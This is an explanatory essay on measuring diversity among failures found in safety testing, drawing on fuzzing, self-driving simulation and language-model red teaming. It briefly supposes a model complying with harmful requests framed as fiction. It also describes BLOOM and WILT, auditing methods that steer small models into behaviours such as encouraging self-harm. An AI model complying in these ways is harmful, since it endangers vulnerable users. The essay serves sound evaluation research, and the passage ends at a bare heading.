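# Diversity in the search for failure cases in safety testing: why it matters and how to measure it

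## When are two failures the same failure?

Safety testing is the search for situations in which a system behaves unacceptably, before people encounter them in real use. In tests of ordinary software, self-driving vehicles and language models, an efficient search often finds the same problem many times, so a long list of failures can contain very little variety. Measuring that variety requires a rule for deciding whether two failures are the same, and testers use several rules that give conflicting results.

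The *system under test* is the program, vehicle or model whose failures the testers are looking for. They usually treat it as a black box, which means they choose an input, run the system and look at what it does. For a vehicle, one input is a whole scenario, with positions, speeds, weather and sensor noise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) includes among the tasks of such testing finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A tester can complete either of the first two tasks by finding a single failure, without looking for a different one.

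A *failure* is a test in which the system does something the tester has defined as unacceptable. The *judge* (software testers say "oracle") is the rule, person or model used to decide whether a test is a failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines failure with a formula. Each scenario x has a danger score μ(x), averaged over the random variation between runs, and x is a failure when μ(x) ≥ γ, where γ is a severity threshold that the tester picks. The tester has only a limited number of runs and wants them to reveal many distinct failures.

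With language models, the same activity is called *red teaming*: trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Its success is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that make the system fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the judge, which decides whether a reply counts as a failure, is only a stand-in for the standard the tester cares about, and often a poor one. A rule that flags every reply containing the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly precise but useless. Even with a flawless judge, the rate doesn't measure whether the failures differ. A rate of 65% could mean that 100 attacks exposed 65 separate weaknesses or that they hit the same weakness 65 times.

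The *cause* of a failure is the defect or learned tendency that produces it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, describe the standard chain for software, in which a developer's mistake puts a fault into the code and running the faulty code may produce a failure. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) adds an erroneous internal state between the fault and the failure, and stresses that a fault does nothing until particular conditions activate it. Those conditions are often broad, so one cause can produce many failures.

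Inputs that cause failures tend to be close together. Huang, Sun and colleagues cite several independent studies in which the neighbours of a failing input mostly failed too. A *failure region* is a connected part of the input space where the system fails. In the notation above, the failing scenarios form the set {x : μ(x) ≥ γ}, and the failure regions are its separate pieces.

### Three senses of "same"

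Two failures can count as the same because their inputs are similar. If the inputs are numeric settings, a tester can measure the distance between them directly. Texts or traffic scenes must first be turned into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, describes each candidate scenario with eleven numbers and discards it as a duplicate unless it differs from earlier ones by about 1.5% per number on average. This check saves computation because it needs no simulation run, but it takes no account of what the system does.

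Two failures can also count as the same because the misbehaviour is similar, but the number of distinct failures then depends heavily on how finely the misbehaviour is described. Humeniuk and colleagues first describe each collision by the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps. After they remove close copies, roughly 200 failures remain for each of the two driving controllers they tested. They then describe the same collisions as sequences of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, collision", and group sequences that can be turned into one another with few edits. This leaves about 12 groups. They added the second description because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions can look distinct in the raw numbers although they are alike at a higher level. They tuned both procedures against sets of about 100 scenarios that people had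 sorted by hand, so human judgement set the level of detail in each case.

In the third sense, two failures are the same if they have the same cause. This is the sense developers care about, because a repair removes a cause. A natural test is to change the suspected cause and see which failures go away. *FuzzerAid* (2022) applies this test to fuzzing, which runs a program on automatically generated inputs until it crashes. It uses the developers' own patches to decide which crashes belong to which bug.

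The patch test is useful but can miscount causes. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* warns that a change that cures one failure need not cure other, related failures, so a narrow patch can make one cause look like several. A broad patch can make separate causes look like one. For example, if a developer rejects all long inputs, two unrelated bugs that both need long inputs disappear together. The test is harder to apply to trained models, because a learned tendency has no line of code to correct and retraining may change other behaviour too. In practice, testers often know the inputs and the misbehaviour, and infer the cause.

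A current case shows how uncertain that inference can be. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has counted many incidents in which Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 of the vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, Waymo finished a software fix on all affected vehicles on November 17, 2025, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after that date. To someone watching from the street, the incidents are all the same failure, because in each one a car passes a bus it should have waited for. But the fix may have left the original cause partly in place, or it may have removed that cause while a different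 one produced the same behaviour. The query is meant to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### Two hard cases

Two nearly identical inputs can fail for different reasons. Suppose a program calculates travel time from a distance and a whole-number speed. At speed 0 it crashes because it divides by zero. At speed −1 the division works but gives a negative travel time, and the program crashes when it looks that time up in a table. The inputs differ by one, and the user sees a crash both times. A tester who filters by similarity of input or of misbehaviour will discard the second crash as a *near-duplicate*, a failure that differs from one already found only in details that do not matter to its cause. But the two crashes have different causes, and guarding the division against zero would fix only the first.

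Misbehaviours in real software can coincide just as closely. In *FirmReBugger*, a benchmark for fuzzing the software inside small devices, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) describe a program with two buffers (fixed-size stretches of memory) near each other. Writing too much data to either buffer overwrites the same stored address, and the program crashes at the same place when it later uses that address. A tool that identifies crashes by location counts the two bugs as one, so a developer who trusts the tool may never learn of the second.

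Conversely, two very different inputs can fail for the same reason. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives the simple example of a program that copies text into a buffer without checking its length, so any text that is too long will probably crash it. A chapter of a novel and ten thousand zeros could both crash the program because of that one missing check. Something similar plausibly happens in language models. If a model complies with harmful requests whenever they are presented as fiction, a sea story and a hospital drama can share hardly a word and still succeed because of the same tendency.

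Comparing the misbehaviour is not a reliable way to tell whether two failures are the same. Many fuzzing tools compare the call stack, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash. Duong and colleagues show two crashes caused by a single bug. A hardware signal arrived slightly later the second time, after the program had run one more function, so the stacks differ and the tool reports two bugs.

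The fuzzer AFL uses another rule, described in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018). AFL counts a crash as new if the run took a jump in the code that no earlier crash had taken, or if it skipped a jump that all earlier crashes had taken. A detour unrelated to the bug is therefore enough to make a crash count as new. In the *FuzzerAid* experiments, AFL split the crashes from one bug into 109 groups.

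Newer benchmarks use coarser labels. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which measures how well language models find bugs, labels each crash with its type and up to three function names, ignoring functions that belong to the surrounding system. A crash counts only if three executions in a row give the same label, and repeated labels within a challenge add nothing to the score. This should remove much of the inflation. However, two bugs that crash in the same way in the same functions get the same label, because the label still describes the misbehaviour rather than the bug.

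### Causes and failure regions do not pair off

It would be convenient if each failure region had one cause and each cause one region. The travel-time program already breaks the rule, since every speed from 0 downwards crashes it. That is one unbroken failure region with two causes inside it. A calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year breaks the rule from the other side. It is right about 2000 and wrong about 1900, 2100 and 2200, so a single defect produces a scatter of failure regions, each one year wide. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, conclude that a tester cannot simply read the number of faults off a count of failure regions, since several faults may share one region and one fault may produce many. (The shapes that the regions take matter for some search methods, which a later section covers.)

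The number of regions also depends on the tester's choices. Imagine a car whose camera fails when the sun is low. The failures form two regions, morning and evening, if the tester describes scenarios by time of day, but only one if the tester uses the sun's height above the horizon. The severity threshold γ has a similar effect. If a moderately dangerous stretch lies between two peaks of danger, a low threshold gives one region covering both peaks and a high threshold gives two. The car's defects are the same in every case, so the count of failure regions depends partly on the system and partly on the test set-up. It can serve as an estimate of the number of causes only when the tester has some reason to think that regions correspond one-to-one with causes.

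### A driving assistant with two failure regions

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which each failure region has its own cause. A driving assistant has exactly two failure regions. One is low sun, which covers 4% of test conditions, and the other is a rare merging manoeuvre, which covers 0.1%. The regions do not overlap, and every test inside either of them ends in failure.

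Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conditions at random. On average, they will find about 40 low-sun failures and one merging failure. But each test misses the merging region with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The tester would then see about 40 failures and no sign that the assistant has a second problem. Reducing that risk below 5% would take about 3,000 tests.

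Suppose the tester replaces random sampling with a hill-climbing search. It draws conditions at random until the assistant fails once, then alters the failing scenario slightly, keeps the change if the danger score goes up, and repeats. The first failure comes from the low-sun region about 98% of the time, because that region is forty times the size of the merging region. Similar scenarios also fail, so the search may return 500 failures, all from the low-sun region. It can't reach the merging region because it would have to pass through conditions in which the assistant drives safely and the score drops, and it accepts only changes that raise the score. It would then have found about twelve times as many failures as random testing, but only one of the two problems.

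Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the testers added noise to the position at which the truck perceived it. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs when a trained search chose the noise. The researchers report that this kind of search is prone to settle on a single pattern. Yet when they sorted 300 of its failures by the shape of the noise, they got three clusters. Nobody has checked whether these clusters correspond to three defects in the planner.

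A second search method in the same study produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the authors consider these more likely to occur and more diverse. They also checked whether the truck could physically have braked in time in each collision. It could not have in four of the nine, and they attributed the other five to the planner.

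## Why are many near-identical failures worth little?

The hill-climbing search in the driving example returned 500 failures, all caused by low sun, and 499 of them would have been of little use to the developers. Developers test to find what needs repair and to judge how much danger remains. Repairing a cause removes every failure it produces. Once developers have found a cause from one failure, a near-duplicate can only show them the same cause again, yet it still takes a test run and often an analyst's time. A tester with a limited budget should therefore prefer a failure with a new cause to another copy of an old one.

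Each of these steps has exceptions, and one is serious enough that researchers have built a tool to generate variants of a known failure.

### One repair removes many failures

Much of the argument depends on what a repair fixes, and there is good evidence on this from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Syzbot, a system that Google started, fuzzes the kernel continuously and reports crashes to kernel developers. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, collected all the Syzbot bugs that developers had fixed between September 2017 and November 2020, and grouped the crash reports by the patch that closed them. Five kernel experts then examined a sample of 120 groups by hand. They found some records that named the wrong patch, but no patch that had fixed several bugs. This is partly because kernel developers enforce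 a rule of one patch per bug.

Holmes and Groce (2018), in *Causal Distance-Metric-Based Assistance for Debugging After Compiler Fuzzing*, run a version of the patch test that needs no finished patches. They make many small changes to a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and record which failures each change stops. A change with broad effects, such as switching off all the compiler's speed optimisations, would stop failures with many separate causes. So they compare the whole set of changes that stops one failure with the set that stops another, and take a large overlap as a sign that the two failures share a cause.

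A fix can also remove only part of a cause, as Waymo's school-bus fix may have done. Another failure of the same kind is then valuable information.

### The argument as a coverage function

A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or mechanism. Give each mode m a weight w(m) for the severity of its failures. The value of a set S of failures is then

V(S) = Σ w(m), summed over the modes m that have at least one failure in S.

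Mathematicians call this a coverage function because it adds up w(m) for the modes the set covers and ignores how many failures come from each. A new failure raises V by w(m) if its mode is missing from the set, and by zero otherwise. If developers have time to study only k failures, they do best with one from each of the k most severe modes. Any selection with two failures from one mode improves if they replace one of the two with a failure from a missing mode.

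If both modes in the driving example have weight 1, the hill-climbing search ends with V = 1, all of it from the first failure. The other 499 add nothing. A random sample of 1,000 tests is practically certain to include low sun and has a 63% chance of including the merging manoeuvre, so its expected V is 1.63. Another 1,000 random tests would raise this to 1.86, whereas another 500 low-sun failures would leave the hill-climbing search at 1.

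The repeats also used up test runs. If the tester had spent 500 runs on random conditions instead, they would have had a 39% chance of finding the merging failure. The gap in expected value between the two methods widens if merging failures are more serious. With a weight of 5 for merging, the expected values are about 1.1 for hill climbing and 4.2 for 1,000 random tests.

The formula assumes that the tester knows which mode each failure belongs to, but automatic grouping can split one mode or merge two. Splitting a mode wastes time on studying a repeat, while merging two can lead the tester to discard a new mode, losing w(m) and possibly missing a fatal defect. When the grouping is doubtful and the possible harm is large, it makes sense to look at the extra failure.

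### How much of a failure list is repetition?

Syzbot produced more than 10 million crash reports in three years, and the vast majority were repeats. Mu and colleagues counted 3,243,946 reports from the 1,686 bugs that were fixed, or about 1,900 per bug. Slow repair explains part of this repetition. Even a bug that Syzbot had filed under a single title typically stayed open for about 70 days, and Syzbot could keep triggering it all that time.

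Nearly all of these repeats took no human effort. Syzbot files crashes of the same type in the same function under one title, which reduced the 3.24 million reports to 2,526 titles. The duplicates that did take work were the 840 surplus titles, a third of the total, which looked like new bugs to the maintainers. For about a sixth of the bugs with several titles, completely separate groups of maintainers handled the different titles. The researchers' analysts needed about eight hours per bug, mostly to understand the cause and trace its effects.

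Bugs with several titles also stayed open longer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers counted a bug as open until its last title closed, and a bug that stays open longer has more time to collect titles.

The problem has since spread from one fuzzer to many people with similar tools. Willy Tarreau, lead developer of HAProxy, wrote in a comment reprinted by Willison (2026) that reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most are now correct, but every day different people report the same bug, which Tarreau says never happened before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* (2026), Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed researchers who run the same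 AI tools on the same code.

In compiler testing, some bugs cause far more failures than others. For *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), Chen, Groce and colleagues ran random program generators for several days against GCC 4.3.0, a C compiler, and SpiderMonkey 1.6, the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's browser. They collected 3,799 failing tests caused by 46 bugs in GCC and 2,603 caused by 28 bugs in SpiderMonkey. The generators triggered some bugs thousands of times more often than others.

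Even after the researchers had shortened the SpiderMonkey tests and deleted identical ones, a developer who read 15 of them in random order would find only about five different bugs. When the researchers ranked the tests so that dissimilar ones came first, the top 15 exposed 11. They also knew of several industrial compiler developers who had stopped using the C generator because, although it was still finding bugs, sifting through its output each morning was no longer worth the effort.

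Holmes and Groce describe the pattern as a power law. A few causes account for most failures, and many or even most causes produce only one or two failures each, even in sets of 1,000 or more failures. Suppose one cause produces 900 of 1,000 failures and fifty other causes produce two each. A tester who picks fifteen failures at random will typically get 13 or 14 from the common cause, and so will find only two or three of the 51 causes.

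The evidence for such a steep curve is narrower than it looks from the number of publications. Holmes and Groce reuse the failures that Chen and colleagues collected, and Chen and colleagues deliberately picked compiler versions with enough bugs to give useful statistics. Failures of driving software can be lopsided too. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,000 simulated runs of the Autoware driving software, 169 of which failed. The car ran a red light in 150 of the failed runs and collided with something in 23 (some runs had both problems). Because these labels describe the misbehaviour, the number of causes behind the 150 is unknown.

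If failures are this uneven, a tester can't judge a search method by how many it finds. Groce (2021), in *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom*, compares testing to a scavenger hunt in which the team has no list of items. Splitting up may help, since a teacup with blue flowers and a Bunsen burner are probably in different places. Similarly, a method that finds fewer bugs on average can be worth running if it finds some that the best method misses.

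Groce gives two examples of bugs that are easier or harder to find depending on the length of the test. One appears only when a test calls the same function 65 times, so short tests never trigger it. Another disappears as soon as the test calls some other function, so many short tests are the best way to catch it. Groce also ran tests of different lengths on eight Python libraries and measured how much code they reached. The best length for a library ranged from 10 to 1,000 calls, and every library had at least two stretches of code whose best length was far from that of the library as a whole.

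When a good fuzzer stops finding anything new, Groce recommends trying worse ones, and reports that running more fuzzers for longer helped the team testing Bitcoin's core software. In terms of the coverage function, a method's value is the weight of the modes it adds to those already found, and its average performance can be a poor guide to that value.

### What repeats reveal about frequency

A second failure of the same mode adds nothing to V, but counting repeats can show how often the mode occurs. In the random sample of 1,000 driving conditions, about 40 low-sun failures let the tester estimate that region's share at 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The tester learns much less from the single merging failure, which is compatible with a share anywhere from a few thousandths of a percent to about half a percent. Anyone who has to judge the remaining danger needs more than one failure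 per mode.

This works because the tester drew the conditions at random. The 500 low-sun failures from the hill-climbing search say nothing about how common low sun is, since the search stayed in that region by design. Likewise, the high collision rate of the simulated truck under a trained search describes the search far more than the truck. So the objection rescues repeats from random sampling under realistic conditions. It does little for the near-duplicates that an efficient search piles up. (Estimating how many modes are still missing is a separate problem, with its own statistics.)

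Duplicate reports from independent people also show that an attacker with the same tools could probably find the weakness. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, because other researchers tend to find the same bug at the same time, often on the same day. A second report therefore gives maintainers a reason to hurry, though they learn very little more from the tenth.

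### Variants that test a diagnosis or a repair

Some repeats of a failure differ from the original in ways that help to explain it. Mu and colleagues describe a kernel bug that sometimes looked like a read past the end of a block of memory and sometimes like a read from memory the kernel had already released. The maintainers first saw only reports of the first kind, concluded that the kernel was copying too much data, and deployed a patch that limited the amount. Later they linked the two kinds of report and realised that the kernel was using memory it had released. One report of the second kind exposed a mistake that more reports of the first kind would not have revealed, because they fitted the wrong diagnosis.

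Developers also need variants of a failure after a repair. Suppose the developers of the driving assistant receive one failure, with the sun ten degrees above the horizon, and change the software so that this scenario passes. They may have fixed the camera's trouble with glare in general or only at that sun height. To find out, they need to vary the sun's height, the weather and the road while keeping the glare. Some variants will pass even in the old software, which helps to show where the failure region ends.

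Cao and colleagues built Bug2Scenario to produce such variants. It starts from one simulated failure and records the interaction that seems to have caused it, such as another road user blocking the car's route. A language model then proposes changes to the traffic, route or weather that should preserve the interaction, and fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario the simulator can run. Two doctoral students reviewed the videos and logs to decide whether the original mechanism was still present.

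The simpler method used for comparison gave the same language models only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure. Each method produced 180 candidates from the same 30 failures. Bug2Scenario clearly preserved the mechanism in 65 cases and the simpler method in 53, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.104). With partial matches included, the totals were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011).

Even that second result deserves some caution, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent, although six language models worked on each of the 30 failures. For starting failures that involved a collision, Bug2Scenario also did slightly worse than the simpler method, with 8 clear successes in 72 attempts against 11.

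The experiment shows that useful variants are hard to make. Of Bug2Scenario's 180 candidates, 94 made the driving software fail in some way, but only 65 clearly reproduced the original mechanism. A developer who accepted every failing variant would have tested the repair partly against other problems. For the same reason, the extra failures left over from an efficient search are a poor substitute for such variants. They cluster wherever the search ended up, and nobody has checked that they vary the conditions that matter.

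The case for variants is stronger still with trained models, because developers often repair them by training on examples of the behaviour they want to remove. One example is seldom enough for that, so the assumption that one failure leads to one repair becomes much weaker.

### One common failure or ten exotic ones

A tester who counts modes may also end up collecting mostly rare failures. If low sun occurs in 4% of conditions and ten other equally severe failure modes each occur in 0.001%, V is 10 for the rare modes together and 1 for low sun. Yet fixing the low-sun failure would prevent 400 times as many failures as fixing the other ten.

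The weights cause this problem. If w(m) is severity multiplied by frequency, V becomes the expected harm that developers could prevent by fixing the modes in the set, and low sun scores far higher. Repeats still add nothing to the sum, though a tester may need them to estimate the weights.

A failure's frequency can also understate its importance. If someone is trying to cause the failure, a rare weakness becomes common once they learn how to trigger it. And a widely used system encounters so many situations that rare failures add up. The merging failure, which occurs in 0.1% of conditions, would happen about a thousand times in a million situations.

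Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that developers get little from language model failures that depend on inputs no user would type or replies the model would almost never give. They want examples that could plausibly arise in use, because developers can study those to diagnose the cause, train the behaviour out or improve a monitor. Their method builds on BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios for a named behaviour, plays the user and scores the replies of the model under test.

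The new part, WILT, revises the simulated user's approach after each round and also steers the replies. At each step it scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) with the formula

log p(token, ordinary conversation) + β log p(token, model instructed to show the behaviour),

where β sets the strength of the steering. It rules out tokens that the unsteered model considers too unlikely. The replies therefore lean towards the behaviour while remaining things the model might have produced anyway.

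The researchers tested four small models on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each combination. WILT scored higher than plain BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations, with the same computing time. For encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. The unsteered model assigned WILT's replies at least as high a probability as BLOOM's, typically 40% per token against 27.5%.

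These scores measure how strongly the behaviour appears in the invented scenarios, not how often users would encounter it. The probability per token doesn't measure that frequency either. At 40% per token, a specific 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and any particular long reply is similarly improbable.

To get a better idea of frequency, the researchers counted how many ordinary replies they had to sample before the best ones scored as high as a single steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. For Qwen3.5-4B it was 63 for political bias and 898 for encouragement of self-harm, although steering had raised the two scores by similar amounts. So WILT is good at avoiding exotic failures, but a tester who wants to know which of two plausible failures is more common still has to sample without steering.

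### Broad first, then deep

Diversity should come first when the aim is to find what needs repair, especially when developers can study only a few failures or when an attacker will choose the weakest point. Collecting many variants of one failure becomes worthwhile once developers have picked a failure mode to work on and need the variants to diagnose it, train against it or check the fix. Deciding whether the system is safe enough to release requires both a broad list of failure modes and an estimate of how often each occurs. That estimate has to come from realistic random tests that count every repeat.

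For the driving assistant, random testing would find the first failure after about 24 tests on average, and that failure would almost always occur in low sun. If the tester then excluded low sun from the search, finding the merging failure would take roughly another 960 tests. Running several hundred low-sun variants is better left until the developers have changed the software. This plan depends on the tester recognising from one or a few failures that the height of the sun was what mattered.

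## Do a few key variables recur across failures?

A *key variable* is one of the few features of a test that largely determine whether the system fails. For almost all failures of the driving assistant, the key variable is the height of the sun, while the colour of the car ahead makes no difference. A tester who knows the key variables can recognise likely near-duplicates before anyone repairs the system, and can choose new tests that differ from the old ones in those variables.

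Software researchers have argued for more than two decades that a handful of variables controls most of what a program does. That could mean that each failure depends on only a few variables, or that the same few variables matter across many failures. A program with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs, so it could have 190 bugs that each depend on a different pair. There is fairly good evidence that single failures depend on few variables, but much less evidence that the same variables recur.

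### How many conditions does a failure need?

In an example from Kuhn (2012), a machine fails when its altitude setting is zero and its flow rate is below 2.2 litres per minute. If the altitude is zero, the program then checks the flow rate, and the bug is in the code that runs when the flow is also below 2.2, so neither condition causes the failure by itself.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted such conditions for real bugs. They examined 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing, and compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed a single condition, nearly all needed four or fewer, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, gives the same upper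 limit for thousands of failure reports.

This makes testing far more manageable. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a system with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. It has 10²⁰ possible settings, too many to test. But a bug that needs four particular values will show up in any test that contains all four, and every test contains 4,845 different sets of four. About 20,000 well-chosen tests are therefore enough to cover all 48 million combinations of four values.

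This method has limits. Testers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into a few classes and hope that the software behaves the same way for every value in a class. The method also works less well for software that depends on the order of events. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) point out in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* that testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger their worst bug.

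The counts may also be too low. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls described the failure in enough detail to count its conditions, and complicated failures are probably the hardest to describe. People also report only the failures they run into. If a bug needs seven conditions and each holds a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all seven occur together once in ten million runs. Some of the browser and server counts are too high, though, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary whenever a report was unclear. NIST called the data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

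Even if the counts are right, each describes only one failure. Kuhn and colleagues did not report whether the same inputs recurred across failures.

### "Keys" and sparsity of influence

The stronger claim comes mainly from Tim Menzies, a software engineering researcher at North Carolina State University, and his collaborators, who call the controlling variables "keys". Gay (2010) explains the idea in *A Baseline Method For Search-Based Software Engineering* with a toy model of 20 true-or-false variables, which has about a million possible states. Two chains of reasoning lead to the goal, one requiring a variable g to be true and the other requiring it to be false. Every later disagreement between the chains follows from g, so the only real decision is the value of g, and only two of the million states are relevant to reaching the goal.

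*Faster SAT Solving for Software with Repeated Structures* (Chen, Shen and Menzies, 2021) suggests two reasons why real software might have keys. People write simple, repetitive code because other people have to understand it, and programmers tend to concentrate on the small parts of a system they already know. If that is correct, keys could become less common as language models write more of the code, as *From Verification to Herding* (Menzies and Ganguly, 2026) acknowledges.

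Menzies and Ganguly call the general claim *sparsity of influence*. They say that fewer than ten variables often govern a program's behaviour, and collect evidence from several fields. Some comes from logic puzzles with thousands of true-or-false variables, of the kind engineers use for planning and for checking hardware. Such a puzzle may have a "backdoor", a set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest easy to solve.

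In the paper's text, these backdoors have fewer than a dozen variables, but its table lists five puzzles with backdoors of 12, 23, 53, 167 and 290 variables. Even 290 is a big reduction from the 3,375 variables in that puzzle, but it leaves 2²⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Besides, a backdoor makes a puzzle quicker to solve, and it need not have anything to do with why a program fails.

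Their new evidence is an experiment with a search program called EZR. It starts with four random settings of a system, ranks all the settings tried so far, and splits them into a small "best" group and a "rest" group. It then builds new settings from values that are common in the best group and uncommon in the rest, and repeats. On 63 tasks, EZR needed only 32 trials to get 90% of the way from an average random setting to the best known setting, and reached 92% with 128 trials.

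Menzies and Ganguly consider this proof of sparsity, because they would expect a system with many influential variables to need hundreds of trials. Their conclusion is too strong, because good results after a few trials may only mean that good settings are common. However many variables matter, 32 settings drawn at random have a 97% chance of including at least one from the best tenth.

The tasks are also quite unlike a search for failures. Most involve optimisation, such as tuning a compiler or a video encoder, and the closest to failure search is a group about choosing efficient sets of tests. Someone tuning a compiler needs only one good setting, so Menzies and Ganguly can reasonably argue, in a footnote, that most valuable solutions lie in a small part of the space and that there is little point in measuring how widely a search has spread.

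That advice would be harmful for a tester. If EZR searched for failures of the driving assistant, it would probably include low sun in its later tests and miss the merging failure, as the hill-climbing search did. Menzies and Ganguly accept that there is a case for ignoring sparsity and taking more samples when safety is at stake.

### Scoring variables by comparing failures with passes

EZR's way of finding influential values is still useful to testers. They only have to replace the best group with failures and the rest with passes. For a value or range r of some variable, such as "wet road", the contrast score is then

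Score(r) = P(r | failure)² / P(r | pass).

Suppose the road was wet in 80% of a vehicle's failures and 20% of its passes. Wet road scores 0.8² / 0.2 = 3.2. If a passenger was in the back seat in 30% of failures and 25% of passes, that value scores only 0.3² / 0.25 = 0.36. A value that is equally common in failures and passes scores its own frequency, so it can never score above 1.

The square keeps rare values from dominating. In Gay's example, a value appears in 10 of the 1,000 best results and 5 of the other 9,000. A plain ratio would be 18, well above the ratio of 4 for wet road, although the value is absent from 99% of the best results. With the square, it scores 0.18.

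Unfortunately, a tester looking for different kinds of failure may want those rare values. The random sample from the driving assistant had 40 low-sun failures and one merging failure. Neither condition appears in any passing test, so the formula would divide by zero. Menzies and Ganguly avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator. If that number is 0.01, low sun scores about 95 and merging scores 0.06. Merging then ranks below having a passenger in the back seat, even though it led to failure every time it appeared in the sample.

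The tester can fix this by setting aside the failures that low sun explains and recalculating the scores. Merging then scores 100 because it is present in the one failure that remains, but any other unusual feature of that test will score just as highly. The tester needs to find a few more merging failures, or deliberately vary this one, to learn which feature mattered.

The score is also computed for one value at a time, so it can miss failures caused by a combination of values. Suppose a program fails whenever two computers have different clock settings, and half the computers use summer time. Each setting of each computer then appears in half the failures and half the passes, so every setting scores 0.5, even though the two settings together determine whether the program fails.

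### What NASA's simulations showed

Gay, Menzies and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding the Control Variables for Complex System Behavior* (2010), tested methods of this kind on simulations of spacecraft re-entry and launch aborts. One set of simulations recorded 52 variables and the other 249. Their program TAR3 divides each variable into ranges, checks how much more common failures are within each range, and combines promising ranges into a short rule. For example, a rule might be that the parachutes fail when the wind is strong and the craft's centre of gravity lies within certain limits.

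The researchers limited the rules to at most four variables. They describe this limit as a rule of thumb, chosen partly because people find longer rules hard to grasp. The shortness of the rules is therefore no evidence that four variables are enough. The number of failures the rules cover is more informative.

When the researchers pooled all types of failure, TAR3's rules typically covered only 22% of the failures in one set of simulations and 23% in the other. A second program, TAR4.1, which uses a squared score much like the one above, covered 59% and 48%, but most of the runs that matched its rules were not failures.

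The researchers then examined a single type of failure in the larger set, in which the craft exceeded a limit on its sideslip angle. Almost every run that matched a rule now failed in that way. For TAR3, the share rose from 58% to 100%. This suggests that different types of failure have different key variables, and that pooling the failures makes those variables harder to identify. It also counts against there being one small set of key variables for the whole system.

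Even for this one type, the rules covered fewer than 40% of the failures. The others may have depended on different variables, or on something missing from the data. Analysts had picked the recorded variables from thousands of simulator inputs, and Gay and colleagues warn that they may have left out the important ones.

### Explaining one failure by changing it

A high contrast score shows that a value and a failure occur together, not that the value causes the failure. For example, when the sun is low, shadows are long and many people are driving to or from work. If one of these three features causes failures, all three will score well. To separate their effects, the tester has to change one feature and keep the others fixed, which is easy in a simulator.

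*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why simulated cars crash on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. A *sufficient* explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the rest of the track is empty. A *necessary* explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

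In one of their examples, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so a tester might expect that removing obstacle 3 would prevent it. It doesn't, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. The tester has to remove both 1 and 3. (Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but that is not very illuminating.)

So even a single crash may have more than one set of key variables. A developer who wants to reproduce the crash in new surroundings can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary everything else. Someone who wants to know what would have prevented it needs the pair of obstacles 1 and 3.

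These explanations are more trustworthy than a contrast score, but they take many simulation runs. The program removes random groups of obstacles, records which removals prevent the crash, and uses the results to rank the obstacles. It then removes them in that order until the crash disappears, and puts back any whose removal made no difference. This took between about 50 and 2,300 runs per crash, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. Checking every group in order of size took between about 160 and 3,200. A tester with hundreds of failures would have time to explain only a few of them this way.

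### Key variables in requests to language models

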